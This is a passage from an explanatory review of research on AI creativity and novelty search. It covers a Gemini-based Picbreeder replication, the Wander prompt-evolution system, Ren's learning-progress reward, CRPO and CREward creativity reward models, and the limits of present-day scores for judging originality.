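The Picbreeder replication by Earle and colleagues tests whether models can also do the choosing. Its agents were copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that processes both text and images. In each session, an agent bred pictures for 20 generations and published one for others to build on. The researchers had to fix the number of generations because agents that could stop at any time published almost immediately. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated it with six random seeds.

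Coverage was measured by picking 100 widely spaced pictures and finding how large the circles around them had to be to take in the whole archive. Visual coverage uses the pictures, and semantic coverage uses captions. Tree balance is higher when the family tree branches more evenly.

| Who chose the pictures | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the original site | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
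| Default agents | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The default agents explored hardly more widely than random choice did. Their pictures were more recognizable, and their archives matched 1,824 common objects nearly as well as people's did, but they kept returning to the same few images. More memory didn't reliably help. Agents that remembered ten earlier steps filled their archives with near-identical soda cans seen from above.

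People may do better partly because they differ from one another. To imitate this, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 personality traits and gave each session one at random. With only ten traits, each agent kept making its own kind of picture, and one looking for "the dry red color of terracotta clay" published many almost identical red swatches. With 1,000 traits, an agent rarely found its own kind of picture among the 100 on offer, so it probably had to build on something it would not have chosen. Coverage rose to near or slightly above the human level.

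However, noise-like patterns now made up 10 to 20% of the archives. These archives had the highest semantic coverage, which is a reason to distrust the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the captions, and a model can give almost any caption to a picture with no clear subject. Earle and colleagues compare these pictures to adversarial attacks, images that cause a model to detect something that isn't there. Tree balance has a similar flaw, since random choice scores highest on it.

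Earle and colleagues consider the human archive more diverse and evocative than anything their agents made, and they call for studies with human judges. Using a newer model may not close the gap, because Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor and concentrated more on perfecting particular images.

### Wander

*Evolve to Inspire* (Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues, 2025) presents Wander, a system that applies novelty search to prompts. GPT-4o-mini rewrites a prompt, FLUX-dev generates a picture from it, and the program scores the picture's novelty against a pool of earlier ones. If the new picture scores higher than the least novel one in the pool, it replaces that picture.

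The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. Wander averaged 3.60, while Lluminate, a similar system that used about seven times as much text, averaged 3.29. Much of the gain came from ten instructions telling the language model what to change, such as the lighting, the mood or the medium. Without them, Wander scored 2.61.

One of the model's ten instructions is to think of an artist and make the picture similar to that artist's work. Wander compares pictures only with its own pool, so an imitation of Monet counts as novel if the pool doesn't contain one yet. In longer runs, the Vendi score leveled off around the hundredth generation. Rewriting prompts cannot change the image generator, so the search may have used up the variety that prompts alone can produce.

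Inch and colleagues did not evaluate the quality of the pictures. They had first tried a quality diversity method, in which a vision-language model placed pictures in a grid and rated them, but the model put similar pictures in different cells and gave inconsistent ratings. Wander can therefore give someone a wider range of pictures to choose from, but the person still has to decide which are worth keeping.

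### Unfamiliar at first, but quickly learned

Distance alone can't separate a new style from noise. Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, proposed a reward in May 2026 that tries to do so. A "Creator" makes a picture, and an "Appraiser", a model that tries to predict or describe pictures, trains on it for a few steps. The basic reward is

reward = L₀ − L_T

where L₀ is the Appraiser's error when it first meets the picture and L_T is its error after T training steps. A familiar picture earns little because the error starts low. Pure noise should also earn little, because there is no pattern to learn.

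In practice, the error on noise starts so high that even a modest improvement can look large. In a version for handwritten digits, Ren therefore multiplied the reward by two factors, one favoring a chosen level of initial unfamiliarity and the other favoring a low final error. An Appraiser trained only on digits then gave higher rewards to Korean and Greek letters than to digits mixed with noise, even when both were equally unfamiliar at first. This is good evidence that the reward can detect structure, but someone still has to choose how unfamiliar a picture should be, as in Berlyne's theory.

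For natural images, Ren used Stable Diffusion as the Creator and CLIP, which matches pictures with text, as the Appraiser. In hand-picked examples, the system made a lion out of autumn leaves when asked for "a photo of a lion", and it turned a cheeseburger into a sunset landscape. A setting called rank controls how much the Appraiser can adapt, and raising it moves pictures further from what Stable Diffusion normally makes.

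| Method | Still showed the requested subject | Distance from normal output |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, normal settings | 96% | 0.11 |
| Ren's reward, rank 4 | 62% | 0.41 |
| Ren's reward, rank 8 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Ren's reward, rank 32 | 7% | 0.66 |
| Weak guidance, scale 1 | 64% | 0.47 |
| Weak guidance, scale 0.5 | 17% | 0.66 |

The distances include only pictures in which a vision-language model still recognized the subject. Turning down classifier-free guidance, so that the generator follows its prompt less closely, did at least as well on these two measures. Ren replies that pictures made at a guidance scale of 1 are blurry and washed out. That may be true, but neither measure captures blur or faded color, and Ren did not test whether people found any of the pictures creative.

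The reward resembles favoring pictures that raters like more after repeated viewing, but the Appraiser's progress measures prediction rather than liking. People can learn a company logo very quickly without admiring it. The Appraiser had only ten steps to learn each natural image, so a work that takes years to understand would earn little. The Appraiser also retains nothing from one picture to the next, so its judgments don't develop with experience. Ren suggests an Appraiser with memory as future work.

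### Learning creativity from human judgment

Another way to separate good novelty from bad is to learn the difference from people. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune presented in 2024, uses a language model to pick interesting new tasks for a learning program to try next. Artiles and colleagues cite it as evidence that language models can usefully judge what people find novel or interesting, at least in fields where a computer can check success. Lehman and Stanley had earlier removed the goal from evolutionary search, and OMNI reintroduces human judgment, through the language model, to decide which differences matter.

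But people can find work interesting without approving of it, which may help OMNI. *Olympia* fascinated the Parisians who jeered at it, so a model of what they found interesting might have given the painting a high score.

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, trained language models on human ratings of creativity. Their dataset contains more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 kinds of creativity test, such as inventing metaphors or finding new uses for objects. Their method, CRPO, adapts Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization. It multiplies the influence of each pair of preferred and rejected responses by

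λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

where the λs are weights that the developer chooses and all four scores describe the *preferred* response. A novel response therefore benefits only if raters already preferred it to something else.

If 30% of raters choose U, the unconventional picture, over C, keeping every vote and counting U's wins twice would raise its effective share from 30% to 46%. But Ismayilzada and colleagues combined each response's ratings into one creativity score and treated the higher-scoring response as preferred, so U would lose if its average were lower, however novel it was. They also trained only on responses whose raters fully agreed, which would exclude a divisive response like U. They acknowledge that this filter may hide genuine disagreement.

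CRPO's raters judged how creative a text was, not how much they liked it, so they could recognize originality in something unpleasant. The tuned models scored higher on novelty, diversity and surprise than GPT-4o and other baselines, but CRPO had trained them on those same measures. Adding the quality score to the training made them less novel or surprising. People judged the version trained without the quality score more creative than every baseline, but this test used only sentence completion. Its 320 comparisons covered 20 pairings of models, or about 16 per pairing if evenly divided.

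*CREward* (Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar reward model for pictures, with separate scores for creative geometry, material and texture. Five people with design training compared pictures of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases. The average rank correlation between two judges was 0.65 for overall creativity but only 0.46 for texture, so even people with similar training disagreed considerably.

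Han and colleagues used these judgments only for testing. The training labels came from Gemma-3, an open Google model, which compared 5,000 pairs of generated pictures. The reward model's correlation with the judges' average ranking was 0.61 overall and 0.76 for texture. The texture correlation is higher than the agreement between human judges, but the comparison favors the model because individual quirks cancel out in an average, making it easier to match than one person's opinion.

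A reward for creativity can still suppress unusual work if it learns what most raters recognize as creative. Anyone can see that a twisted chair with uneven legs differs from an ordinary one. Novelty was harder to recognize in the Art Basel works, and the raters in 2017 missed whatever novelty the fair's selectors had seen in them.

### Why present scores can't settle the question

These papers measure success by present-day ratings or computed scores, such as distances between embeddings. A picture that scores well on both is probably original by present standards, which is useful to anyone who wants fresh ideas. The dispute over preference optimization, however, concerns disliked work that differs greatly from what exists. Such work gets a large distance and a low rating whether it is the next *Rite of Spring* or simply bad.

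In the 2017 experiment, raters gave the Art Basel works an average of 2.8 for liking, the same as they gave the ordinary adversarial network's small pictures, which showed no recognizable subject or style. That score alone would not have distinguished a machine that made work worthy of a leading art fair from one that had failed. Selection by a fair doesn't guarantee lasting value either, because dealers, like the raters, judge work in the present.

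Researchers could adapt the retrospective test described earlier by training a novelty-seeking system and an ordinary generator only on paintings made before 1865, then comparing how often each produces images similar to later work that people now admire. They could not use CLIP to measure similarity, because its training data includes modern images. The test would also not count good art that nobody painted.

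Researchers could run a simpler test by showing new raters the same 125 images from the creative adversarial network, now nine years old, and the same Art Basel works. If liking for one set had risen much more than for the other, that would be a first sign of delayed recognition. However, nine years is a short time, and some of the change might come from people having seen so much machine-made art since.
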